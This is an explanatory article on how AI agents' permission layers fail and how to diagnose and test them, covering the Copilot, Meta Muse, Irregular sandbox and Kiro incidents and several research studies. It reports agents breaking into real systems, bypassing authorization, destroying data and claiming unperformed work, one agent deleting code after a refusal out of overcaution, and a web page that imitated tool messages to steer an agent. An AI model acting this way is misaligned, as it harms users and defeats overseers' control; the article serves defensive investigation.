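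In both cases, a user might have noticed a summary of something confidential. But Microsoft had documented the limit on files, so a careful administrator could have known about that coverage gap. The email fault was different because the software didn't provide the protection described in the documentation.

The email rule also had a documented limit. It covered only emails sent on or after January 1, 2025. A draft is unsent, so an administrator who read this strictly might have concluded that the rule never covered drafts. Microsoft counted drafts as part of the fault in its alert, which suggests that it had meant to protect them.

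### A header that no longer identified local requests

Meta launched Muse, an agent that can act on a user's behalf, on September 8, 2026. Mint describes several protections that Meta built for it. Each agent runs in its own virtual machine, and a separate system called Sentinel controls its internet access. Muse also needs permission for sensitive actions, such as sending email or buying something, and keeps a record of what it does.

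About four months before the launch, an outside researcher got into virtual machines that Meta staff were using to test Muse. Meta disclosed the fault on November 2, and eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* summarises the disclosure.

Meta wanted to keep outsiders away from the conversations and access tokens on these machines. Requests from the machine itself passed through a local proxy, a program that forwards network traffic, and the proxy added a header (a line of information about the request). The authentication check trusted any request with this header. Its reasoning had two steps:

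header present → request came from this machine → admit

The first step held only because of how Meta had arranged the network, and nothing in the header itself guaranteed it. After a system migration added a second proxy layer, external requests could arrive with the same header, and the check admitted them as if they were local.

This is a clear case of drift. The check's code could have stayed the same throughout the migration, and an engineer who reviewed only that code might have found nothing wrong. To catch the problem, the engineers who planned the migration would have had to know that a check elsewhere relied on there being no second proxy.

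Meta paid the researcher $300,000, the largest award in Muse's bug bounty programme. eWEEK gives no date for the migration, so it isn't known how long the machines were open to outsiders. Meta shut the service down, repaired the check and stopped trusting requests just because they were local. The last change matters most in the long run, because without it another migration could cause the same problem. The guard in meta-ads-mcp had a similar weakness, since it checked whether a credential was present but not who had sent it.

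Nobody seems to dispute this account, but it doesn't establish how much harm was done. eWEEK notes that Meta hasn't disclosed how many machines were exposed, what the tokens permitted or whether Meta revoked them. A token for an engineer's real mailbox could do far more harm than one for an empty test account. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that outsiders reached the data of ordinary users, who didn't yet have the product.

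The programme has paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings out of more than 630 submissions. It paid $90,000 for one finding, a fault in a filter that should have removed one-time passcodes from emails. The filter missed some passcodes when the text had unusual formatting, much as Sigdel and Baral's detector missed some secrets in tool output.

Another $90,000 went to a researcher whose web page imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool and got the agent to take actions that its safeguards should have blocked. Meta reports that its classifiers now detect this technique and 100 variations of it. eWEEK points out that nobody has independently confirmed this and that Meta didn't disclose how often the classifiers wrongly flag ordinary pages.

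### The keyboard sale

Muse's permission settings led to a much smaller incident in September 2026. Matt Robb, who reviews technology products, was using the agent to sell a keyboard. He expected it to ask him before accepting an offer, but it accepted one for $600 and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address without asking.

According to Mint, Robb later realised that he had chosen "Always" for the permission. He had thought Muse would still ask about offers. Mint also mentions an error in how the price was displayed, but doesn't explain whether it affected the sale.

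Robb noticed this himself, after the buyer had the address. He could change the setting for future sales but couldn't take the address back. Meta replied that Muse hadn't breached any privacy controls and promised to make the permission prompt clearer.

Meta's reply resembles Microsoft's, but Meta has a stronger case. As far as the account shows, Muse did what its setting allowed, so the enforced policy matched the written one. But Robb misunderstood the setting, and it didn't match what he wanted, so this was a misconfiguration by the definition used earlier.

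The fault isn't entirely Robb's, because a user who sees "Always" has to guess whether it covers replies to one buyer, every step of a sale, or all sales from then on. Meta's promise to reword the prompt suggests that the original wording could have been clearer. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about psychological acceptability applies here, because Robb had to express a detailed wish ("handle the messages, but ask me about offers") by choosing a single word.

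Clearer wording may not be enough. If Muse treats messages and offers as one kind of action, a user can't allow messages and still be asked about offers, however the permission is worded. Muse would then need a separate permission for commitments such as accepting an offer or disclosing an address.

### Security tests without the intended isolation

Irregular is an Israeli company that tests AI models for developers, including how well they can break into computer systems. These tests should take place in a sandbox, where a model can attack simulated targets but can't reach real ones. But in several tests, the models could reach the internet, and some broke into real websites and other systems.

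Bloomberg reports that, within six months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents involving tests overseen by Irregular. In November 2026, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He said that Irregular had not set up the isolation for these tests as it had intended, and that the models had not subverted the safeguards. If so, the sandbox was misconfigured, and the running system permitted contact with outside systems that the intended policy forbade.

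Finding all the incidents took much longer than correcting the setting. Lahav called the fix very straightforward and said that Irregular had made it the same day. According to Mint, Anthropic revealed in July 2026 that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A review in September found a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unrecognised for about eight months, including several weeks when Anthropic already knew of similar incidents.

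On August 31, Anthropic announced that it was setting explicit boundaries for its evaluation environments, checking that sandboxes were properly sealed, and adding monitoring that can intervene during a test. Checking the seal addresses the configuration error most directly. Sending one harmless request to an outside address, the short trial that Dhuri's experiment lacked, would have exposed the error here too.

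Lahav has released few technical details, so outsiders can't check his explanation. Bloomberg notes that he published an 11,000-word blog post in August that didn't address what had gone wrong. His explanation also suits several of the parties, because it makes the fault look simple and already fixed, and makes the models of Irregular's customers look less dangerous than if they had defeated their safeguards. Some cybersecurity experts independently agreed with part of it, saying that correctly configured guardrails might have prevented some of the breaches.

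The configuration error explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they attacked them, which depends on the models and their instructions. OpenAI's incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was different. According to Mint, OpenAI stated that its models had exploited vulnerabilities and communicated through unauthorised channels.

A similar disagreement about blame followed a December 2025 outage at Amazon that involved Kiro, its coding agent. Amazon attributed the outage to misconfigured access controls and disputed a press account that had blamed the agent. Both explanations could be right, because an outage of this kind needs both a harmful decision by the agent and a setting that lets it through. The setting is the failure in the permissions layer, but a company that corrects only the setting still has an agent that may try something harmful elsewhere.

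Blocking all internet access may not be a lasting solution for security tests. Lahav and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, have both argued that realistic tests of hacking ability may require controlled access. Testers would then have to specify which outside systems a model may reach, which gives them more ways to make a mistake than blocking everything.

### What a collection of incidents counts

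Single cases show how a control can fail in practice, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 issues from the public GitHub projects of 13 AI systems. Issues are posts where users of coding agents report problems. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, leaving 789. People then read these and confirmed 547.

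The researchers defined safety failures as unintended harm during ordinary use, so they left out deliberate attacks. They assigned each case to one or more of 33 types. These were the most common:

| Type of failure | Cases, out of 547 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke a constraint or instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| It destroyed data or code | 134 | 24.5% |
| It bypassed an authorization | 100 | 18.3% |
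| It forgot the context of its work | 89 | 16.3% |
| It claimed without evidence to have done something | 86 | 15.7% |

Most of these types don't require any failure of a permissions layer. In one case from the largest group, a developer told the agent to add new code without changing the existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system wouldn't start. The developer had given the instruction to the model in words, so the permissions layer would not have stopped the edit unless the settings contained a matching rule.

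In another case, close to the running example, a developer asked Claude Code to find out why part of a service was returning an authorization error. The agent searched the developer's machine for credentials, found some in a .env-type file and used them in a request, which exposed them in the logs of an outside service. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute this to the model not recognising how sensitive the file was. They mention no deny rule for the file. If there was none, the permissions layer worked as configured, and the lesson is to write one and back it up with a sandbox.

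The 100 authorization bypasses are better candidates. Al Hasan and Biswas define the type as getting around explicit access controls, deny lists or permission boundaries, and their example is an agent that left its authorised folder and changed files in a separate project. But elsewhere they say the group also includes agents that ran commands without the user's verification. An agent can do that simply because its settings don't require verification.

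Each of these cases is a failure of the permissions layer only if a rule in force covered the action and the action went ahead anyway. Public reports rarely contain enough detail to establish both. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore examined only 15 cases to see whether the model or the software around it was at fault. They attributed 9 to the model and 6 to the software.

The researchers call this result preliminary, and it doesn't establish a rate for the whole collection. Even if the sample of 15 had been random, a result of 6 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 20 to 64 percent. The researchers instead drew it from the three most common contributing factors. The surrounding software also does much more than check permissions, such as supplying the model with context and running its tools.

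So the number of permissions-layer failures could be lower or higher than the 100 cases. One developer was building a filter to block offensive usernames, and the code contained a list of offensive words. Claude Code asked to change the file, and the developer chose "No", but the agent deleted the code anyway. Al Hasan and Biswas use this as their example of a model that wrongly treats harmless work as a violation, and they write that the model's safety training overrode the user's control.

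But a model can't carry out a refused call by itself. If the developer's account is accurate, the harness either failed to enforce the refusal or ran a different call that didn't need approval. That would make this case a better candidate for a permissions-layer failure than many of the authorization bypasses, although the researchers presented it as an example of something else.

Their selection process probably removed other such failures. They began with 19 systems and dropped 6 agent frameworks because most of the issues there concerned tools and usage instead of the underlying models. They also removed setup errors and software bugs without operational consequences. A permissions layer is part of the software around the model, so these exclusions would have covered some of its defects. They were reasonable for a study of model failures, but they make the collection a poor basis for counting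 how often permission checks fail.

The collection also doesn't show how often agents fail. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they can't estimate the risk of a given task, because they collected failures and not a sample of all the work that agents did. They rated 326 of the 547 cases as high or critical in severity, but people are more likely to report a deleted database than a badly named variable. More than 65 percent of the cases came from bug fixing and setup work, which may partly reflect how people use these agents. Many involve Claude Code, which the researchers attribute to its popularity and busy issue tracker.

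A smaller database, kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, also focuses on the agent's behaviour. According to Mint, by May 2026 it contained 44 incidents in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intentions. An agent can do that without exceeding its permissions, so this number doesn't measure failures of the permissions layer either.

Harm can go unnoticed for months when nothing breaks. In another of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases, a developer asked Claude Code to set up online infrastructure for 35 megabytes of development data. The agent chose a database meant for large companies, at $375 a month, and the developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400. As far as their report shows, no check failed, because nobody had set a spending limit.

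### What organisations can audit

If a company can't see what its agents did, it may never learn that a permission check failed. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. 84 percent said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49 percent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

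So at least 42 percent of those who claimed visibility couldn't audit everything, even assuming that everyone who could also claimed visibility. The question about visibility is vague enough that a dashboard of connected agents might justify answering yes. The question about auditing concerns the records needed to work out whether an agent had read a forbidden file.

Three in four surveyed organisations reported at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year, though a warning sign may not have involved any unwanted action. About a quarter reported an agent that connected to a system without security approval, and similar shares reported one that reached data it shouldn't have seen or started an action nobody had approved. These answers suggest that agents often do things their organisations don't want, but they don't show how often a permissions layer failed, since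 many of the agents may have had permission to do these things.

The survey offers some support for the idea that missing policies are a large part of the problem. About a quarter of respondents chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, making it the least common choice. Sixty-two percent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Seventy percent now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier.

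Zorz explains the low ranking with comments from Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at Illumio, which sells tools for limiting how far a security breach can spread. Nandakumara thinks organisations hesitate to restrict an agent before they understand what it needs, plan to restrict it later, and rarely do. This is plausible and fits the finding that stricter permissions make more tasks fail in some tests. But Illumio benefits when organisations decide they need more controls of this kind, and the respondents were describing their own practices, which nobody checked.

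Zorz recommends an allow list of the systems, data and actions that an agent may touch, arguing that a control outside the agent holds even if the agent misbehaves. This is true only if the control itself works. Microsoft's DLP rule was also outside the model, but it didn't stop Copilot from using the labelled emails. A company with full audit records could have checked them for labelled emails that Copilot had used. Without those records, it would have had to rely on an employee noticing a confidential email in a summary and reporting it.

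## How a failure is diagnosed

When a company discovers that its agent has done something forbidden, people usually want to know which setting to change. But a new setting won't help if the fault is in the layer's code, and an update won't help if the agent took a route that the layer doesn't cover. An investigator can tell these causes apart by answering seven questions in order:

1. What happened, according to the log of the system that the agent affected?
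2. What did the responsible people want the agent to be allowed to do there?
3. Which policy and software version was the layer using at the time?
4. Did the request reach the decision point?
5. What does the decision point answer when it receives the same request again?
6. If it denied the request, did the denial take effect?
7. Did the system act on the object that the request named?

An early answer can end the investigation. If no process ever opened the .env file, for example, nobody needs to examine the rules that protect it.

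### Start from the effect

The agent's own account is poor evidence of what happened. Agents sometimes report actions they never took, and they can cause damage without noticing, as the airline agent that Reddy and colleagues tested often did. The investigator should therefore start with the log of the database, mail server or file system concerned.

A forbidden request doesn't always have an effect. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) reports 2,054 requests that went beyond the user's task, of which 405 failed even when the service placed no limits on what the agent could do. An investigator who counted requests would have overstated the damage, and might have credited a permissions layer with stopping calls that would have failed anyway.

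The second step is to write down the intended policy for this one action, preferably before anyone opens the settings file. A contract, work ticket or email from before the incident is better evidence of that policy than anyone's memory.

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, automated both steps for simulated workplaces where two agents share a system. Each agent has a written record of the resources it is responsible for, but its permissions also let it change the other agent's. A program reads the log and reports a violation when

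the system permitted the action, and the agent was not responsible for the resource, and the action changed the resource

The program makes this decision without a language model. It looks up responsibility in a record that keeps earlier versions, so it can use the assignment that applied at the time, and it never infers responsibility from a resource's name. Each log entry also contains a digest (a short code computed from the data) that links it to the previous entry, so altering an entry later breaks the chain.

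In one of these workplaces, a queue of security incidents, agents built on three models interfered with the other agent's incident in 54 of 120 runs. A monitor that refused every such action reduced the number to zero. Kanchi treats this result only as a check that the monitor works as built, because the monitor and the detector apply the same test. For the same reason, an investigator learns little by comparing a permissions layer's decisions with a copy of its own rules.

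The detector also misses harm that an agent causes through its own resources. An agent's assignment allowed it to exaggerate the severity of its own incident to get ahead in the queue. In one run this made the other agent miss a deadline, even though a model that reviewed each call had blocked all direct interference. If the company would have forbidden such exaggeration, it misstated its policy on who may change what.

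For the third question, the investigator needs the combined rules from every source, the permission mode, the state of the sandbox and the exact software version. The settings file on disk may have changed since the incident, and restarting or updating the agent can destroy the rest of the evidence. It is best to save all of this before trying any repair.

### Follow the request through the layer

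If the decision point's log has no record of the request, the agent may have taken a route that bypasses the layer, or the log may be incomplete. A harmless test call by the same route can help tell which. If the call succeeds and again leaves no record, while calls by other routes do leave one, the layer probably doesn't cover that route.

If the request did arrive, the investigator replays it in a safe copy of the system with the same version, settings and data. Hagverdiyev's method, paired replay, keeps the request exactly the same because an agent that runs a task twice may ask to delete a file the first time and to read it the second. If the policy also changed between the runs, the investigator couldn't tell whether the policy or the agent's choice caused a different result.

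Hagverdiyev therefore let the model choose a request once, recorded its action, resource and arguments, and submitted the same request under four policies, resetting the data each time. One policy used a valid access token with no limits on actions or resources. The other three limited the token to the task. Of these, one also required proof that the sender owned the token, and another added a separate policy engine.

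The experiment tested five small language models in 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. With the unlimited token, the service carried out 1,649 of the 2,054 requests that went beyond the task. Under each of the three limited policies, it carried out none and refused none of the 2,463 requests within the task. Hagverdiyev points out that a correctly enforced limit should produce zero. The researcher wrote the limits, so the result doesn't show how well a company would write its own. The limits also covered only actions and resources, and in an earlier trial an agent made the same legitimate payment twice without exceeding them.

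If a language model decides whether to allow a call, one replay isn't enough to establish what it originally decided. Sharma and colleagues found that the model may decide differently on the same call, so a denial today doesn't prove that it denied the call last week.

Investigators can also replay a whole archive of calls, but the result depends on what the archive contains. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a test in which a model turned an airline's policy into 16 deny rules. The rules passed 32 of 33 hand-written tests, and the one failure exposed a missing rule against paying for flight changes with a travel certificate. In replays of recorded conversations, however, the rules behaved exactly like a version that a person had checked, evidently because the recordings contained no case in which the missing rule mattered.

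If the log contains a denial, the sixth question is whether the denied call ran anyway. Agents often try something else after a refusal, so the investigator has to match the denial to the effect by call identifier, not just by time. If a different call caused the effect, the enforcement point may have worked correctly, and the investigator then asks why the layer allowed or missed that call.

Finally, the investigator compares the object that the request named with the object that the system used. A symbolic link can make them differ from the start, or someone can redirect the name after the check. Comparing the text of the two paths won't reveal either problem, so the investigator needs a permanent identifier for each object, such as a document number.

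### What the findings indicate

| Findings | Likely kind of failure |
|---|---|
| The target system's log contains no such effect | None; the agent's account is wrong |
| The responsible people had wanted the agent to be free to do this | None in the layer, even if the result was harmful |
| The effect occurred, but neither the request nor a test call by the same route left a record at the decision point | Coverage gap |
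| The written policy forbids the action, but the decision point allows it on replay | Implementation defect in the decision point |
| The decision point denied the call, but the same call ran | Implementation defect in the enforcement point |
| The request named a permitted object, but the system acted on a different one | Implementation defect in how the layer resolves names, or a change between check and use |
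| The settings allow the action, but the person who wrote them thought they didn't | Misconfiguration |
| The settings allow the action, as the person who wrote them knew, but this defeats their purpose | Misstated policy |
| The layer refused such requests until a certain date and then allowed them, though nobody had changed the policy | Drift |
| The layer couldn't complete its check, and the action ran | Failing open: a defect if the documentation promises a refusal, a misconfiguration if somebody chose the wrong setting |

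Several rows can apply to the same failure. Drift describes how a fault arose, while most of the other rows describe where it is. For example, if a migration opens a route around the layer, the result is both drift and a coverage gap.

### What the logs have to record

Each question needs particular information, and a team can't add it after the incident.

| Question | Fields needed |
|---|---|
| 1. Effect | From the target system: time, account, action, object's permanent identifier, result, and the state before and after |
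| 2. Intention | The assigned task, who owned the resource, and dated approvals |
| 3. Policy and version | Software version, permission mode, sandbox state, and a digest of the combined rules that leads to a saved copy |
| 4. Arrival | One identifier for the call, used by the harness, the decision point and, if possible, the target system |
| 5. Replay | Arguments, working folder, caller's identity, any labels or other facts supplied, the verdict, the rule that matched, and any error |
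| 6. Denial | What the enforcement point did, and whether a process started |
| 7. Object | The name in the request, and the permanent identifier both at the check and at the action |

Ordinary logs record only part of what is needed to diagnose a permissions failure. *Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) examined the access logs of nine common programs for four basic facts: who made the request, which object it was for, what action was requested, and the result. Six of the programs recorded all four. Two file services left out the result, and OpenSSH, a program for remote login, left out the object and the action.

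The format of an agent's records also matters. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) tested a system that searches these records for policy violations. The system found 63.6 percent of violations in ordinary records and 79.8 percent when agents also recorded policy-relevant facts in a structured form. In 22 runs with false alarms, the cause was unstructured information in 15 and ambiguity in the policy itself, which better logging can't fix, in 7.

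Logs should survive a crash, too. During Kanchi's experiments, an expired login and a network failure interrupted 50 runs, and the software deleted each partial log before it tried again. Nobody can now tell whether agents had interfered with each other before the interruptions. A company could lose evidence of an incident in the same way if its agent restarts automatically.

Logs that record complete arguments may contain passwords or private text. A team has to restrict access to these logs or replace the secrets with digests. Digests can still be compared, but using them can make an exact replay impossible.

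### Two failing cells out of 72

In a hypothetical example, a company's assistant answers questions from company documents but must not read any labelled Confidential or Restricted. An employee notices a sentence from a confidential contract in the assistant's weekly digest. When an administrator asks about the contract in the chat window, the assistant correctly refuses.

The company has six document folders (Projects, Finance, Contracts, Templates, Shared and Archive) and four entry points to the assistant (chat, search, a summary button and the digest). A document can have one of two labels or none. That makes 6 × 3 × 4 = 72 combinations, or cells. The assistant must not read the document in 48 of them and should read it in the other 24.

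The testers put three documents in each folder, one for each of the two labels and one without a label, and include a unique invented phrase in each document. They ask for every phrase through every entry point. They take the results from the document store's log because the assistant might read a document without mentioning it.

| Entry point | Unlabelled documents read, out of 6 | Confidential, out of 6 | Restricted, out of 6 |
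|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Search | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Summary button | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Weekly digest | 6 | 1 (Archive) | 1 (Archive) |

The assistant read all the unlabelled documents, so the refusals elsewhere can't be due to a broken search or a missing file. Only two cells fail, and both combine the digest with the Archive folder. Testing the digest on the Projects folder, or the chat window on the Archive folder, would have found nothing wrong.

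The testers apply the seven questions to one of the failing cells. The store's log confirms that the assistant opened the document, and a memo from March forbids this. The loaded policy contains the right rule, and the software is the current version. The decision point received the request and allowed it, and the assistant opened the same document that the request named.

In the replay, the recorded request has an empty label field, and the decision point allows it again. When the testers fill in "Confidential", the decision point refuses the request. Older logs show that it also refused such requests until June, when the company moved its archive to a new storage system. The digest still looks up labels in an index under a field name that the new system doesn't use, so it finds none.

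This is drift, and it caused harm because the layer treats a missing label as no label and so fails open. Rewriting the rule would not help. The company should have the digest take the label from the document store when it opens a document, and have the layer refuse any request that arrives without a label value. Documents that really have no label then need an explicit value such as "none".

### What 300 clean tests prove

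Suppose the company had instead tested 300 requests for labelled documents, chosen at random from everyday use, and the assistant had refused them all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

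The rule of three, 3/n, gives a limit of 1 percent here with 95 percent confidence. The approximation is rough for small samples. After 10 runs with no violations, Kanchi gives a limit of 26 percent, while 3/n gives 30 percent.

The assistant receives 40,000 requests for labelled documents a month, so a limit of 1 percent would still be compatible with up to 400 wrong answers. Of those requests, 20 fall into the two failing cells, a rate of 0.05 percent. The chance that 300 random tests would all miss those cells is 0.9995³⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. The company would need about 6,000 random tests for a 95 percent chance of finding the fault, whereas the grid finds it with 72.

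The grid works better than random tests here because the fault is always present in two cells and absent from the others. Random tests follow ordinary use, so they seldom reach a combination that people rarely use. They are still useful for estimating how often failures occur in practice. They also work better than the grid when a reviewer's answers vary, because one test per cell is then weak evidence.

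The grid covers only the factors the testers thought of. Adding five file types would raise the number of forbidden cells from 48 to 240. Testers who can't run them all can choose 30 that include every pair of values, such as Archive with the digest or Restricted with a spreadsheet. Those 30 would still find the fault in the example, but they could miss a fault that appears only with a particular combination of folder, entry point and file type.

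### Tracing the change that opened access

The testers in the example found the June change by reading old logs. Xiang and colleagues built a tool, P-DIFF, that looks for such changes automatically. They chose access logs, which record what the whole system did, because different teams often manage the settings of different components and nobody has a complete history.

P-DIFF learns a decision tree from the log. The tree splits requests by one attribute at a time, such as the folder or the type of action. Each branch ends in the sequence of allow and deny answers over time, instead of the single fixed answer in an ordinary tree. P-DIFF favors splits that leave few changes of answer within each group. Suppose the system always refuses one page and always allows another, and users request them alternately. In a single group, four requests would look like three policy changes, but splitting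 the group by page leaves none.

When a new request is unexpectedly allowed or denied, P-DIFF prompts an administrator to confirm whether anyone meant to change the policy. After an incident, it finds the group that the harmful access belongs to and traces that group's history back to the point where the result changed from deny to allow.

In tests on logs from five systems, P-DIFF detected 93 of 99 policy changes and raised 12 false alarms. It also traced 283 of 303 accesses to the change that had permitted them. Only the data from Wikipedia contained real policy changes, and P-DIFF found all 25 of those without a false alarm. For the other four systems, Xiang and colleagues invented random changes and rewrote the recorded answers to match, so those results are weaker evidence of how the tool would perform on real mistakes.

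P-DIFF has trouble with rarely used objects, which accounted for half of the 18 failed traces examined, so it might miss a fault that affects 20 requests a month. It also could not have found the Copilot fault if the email rule had never worked for drafts, because a fault that has existed from the beginning causes no change for it to detect.

### Testing whether a permission is needed

Sometimes the investigation finds that a rule worked as written but gave the agent more access than it needed. The team then has to decide what it can safely remove. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this by removing one permission at a time. It applies the method to the instruction files in software projects, which an attacker can alter to make an agent ask for extra access.

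In their main example, a developer wants to rename a function, but the project's instructions also tell the agent to upload a file to an outside server. A language model first translates the instructions into separate permissions to read the file, run the transfer program and contact the server. The agent then does the task once with all the permissions and once without each of them, always from the same starting point. Permission p is unnecessary for the task if

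the result passes its tests with p, and it passes them without p, and removing p really reduces what the agent can do

The last condition matters because permissions overlap. If the agent may read a whole folder, removing its separate permission to read one file in that folder changes nothing, so a successful run afterwards doesn't show that the agent can work without the file.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious instruction files and 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of 22 cents per harmless file. By the rule of three, 314 successes would put the miss rate below about 1 percent, but only for files like these. They all came from one benchmark, and the researchers used one model and one task, renaming a function. A harmless file that asks for permission to publish a package could look suspicious in that test, because the task doesn't require publishing one.

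A failed run doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary, since the agent may have failed for another reason. A team also can't remove every permission that the method identifies as unnecessary. If either of two editing programs would do the job, the agent can lose access to one of them, but not both.

### Violations that caused no harm

An agent can skip a required check and still get the right result. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks an airline to cancel a booking and says it was made that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. If the agent believes the customer without looking up the date, and the customer is telling the truth, the final records are correct, but the agent would also have cancelled the booking if the customer had lied.

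To find such cases, the researchers used a tool that turns written policy into small checking programs, then ran these programs on records of finished conversations. Whenever a program needed a fact, such as the booking date, they looked earlier in the conversation for a tool call that had supplied it. If the agent had never obtained the fact, they counted a near miss.

In a test of six models on simulated airline tasks, 8 to 17 percent of the runs in which the agent tried to change a booking ended correctly but contained a near miss. The check that agents skipped most often was whether a new flight was available.

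The detector's accuracy depended on which model wrote its search code. Code from Claude Sonnet 4 found exactly the cases that one researcher had identified by hand in about 400 runs. Code from GPT-5.1-Codex also found them all, but more than half of its reports were false. The method also relies on checking programs written by a language model, which may misrepresent the policy.

Blocking forbidden actions doesn't necessarily make agents check more. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts near misses, which are successful changes made without a required check, per call instead of per run. For an agent without a guard, they made up 25.4 percent of successful changes in airline tasks and 47.6 percent in retail tasks. With PolicyGuard, an earlier system that checks individual actions, the shares were 32.5 and 47.3 percent. With PolicyGuide's own system, which guides the agent through the whole procedure,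 they were 15.6 and 34.7 percent.

Some counts of hidden violations include trivial ones. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score broke at least one procedural rule. But the most common violation was sending the user a message and calling a tool in the same step, which rarely matters for security.

The same idea applies to a permissions layer. Suppose the invented company's decision log contains 1,300 requests with an empty label field in one month, and only 20 of them concern labelled documents. The other 1,280 decisions were correct only because those documents happened to have no label. An alert on empty label fields would have exposed the fault in the first week after the migration, perhaps before the assistant opened anything confidential.

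### Proving the repair

Before installing a repair, the testers run the two failing cells on the old version and confirm that the assistant still reads the documents. They then install the repair and run the same cells again. Without the first run, they can't be sure that the test detects the fault.

The other 70 cells should give the same results as before. A layer that refuses everything would pass all 48 forbidden cells, so the 24 permitted ones matter just as much. Loosening the layer in a hurry is also risky. Xiang and colleagues cite an analysis of how administrators resolved complaints about refused access, which found that 38.1 percent of the changes gave people too much access.

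Next, the company should search for variants, because the same mistake often exists elsewhere. It should look for other features that use the old index and other fields that the layer treats as harmless when empty, such as the caller's identity. It should also check what else contains the same data. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) mentions a government website that leaked confidential gun-permit data in 2022. The site had access rules for a workbook but not for the sheets inside it, so the public could access the underlying data.

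Random testing can find variants that nobody thought of. The team can send the same generated requests to the old and new versions and examine every difference, as Cedar's developers do with their model and production code. The new version should refuse requests without a label, and the team should explain any other difference. This method can't find a fault that both versions share.

Tests before release don't reveal failures that arise later, so the company should also attempt forbidden actions in production. It can leave the 18 test documents in place and request them every night through all four entry points. If the store's log shows that the assistant opened a labelled document, an alarm goes to the people who run the layer. The documents contain only invented text, so a failure exposes no real information. The requests should come from an ordinary user account, because those from a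 special test account might take a different route. The test should also check that the assistant can still open the unlabelled documents, because a test program that has stopped working would also raise no alarms.

With a nightly test, a fault in these cells can go unnoticed for about a day at most, whereas the Copilot fault may have gone unnoticed for months.

Engineers should also run the full grid before and after every migration, and after updates to the agent, the operating system, the login service or the network. They can't limit these runs to changes in the permissions layer, because a migration elsewhere broke the check in Meta's Muse. If any cell changes from refusal to permission, they need to explain why before users move to the new system.

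Monitoring access logs works poorly just after a major system change. One of the websites that Xiang and colleagues studied moved to another server and gained many new pages in the same month. P-DIFF, which learns from access logs, had no history for those pages, so it could only report requests for them as unknown. Its accuracy recovered in the following months as it learned from the new logs, but until then the administrators would have had to check access to the new pages themselves.
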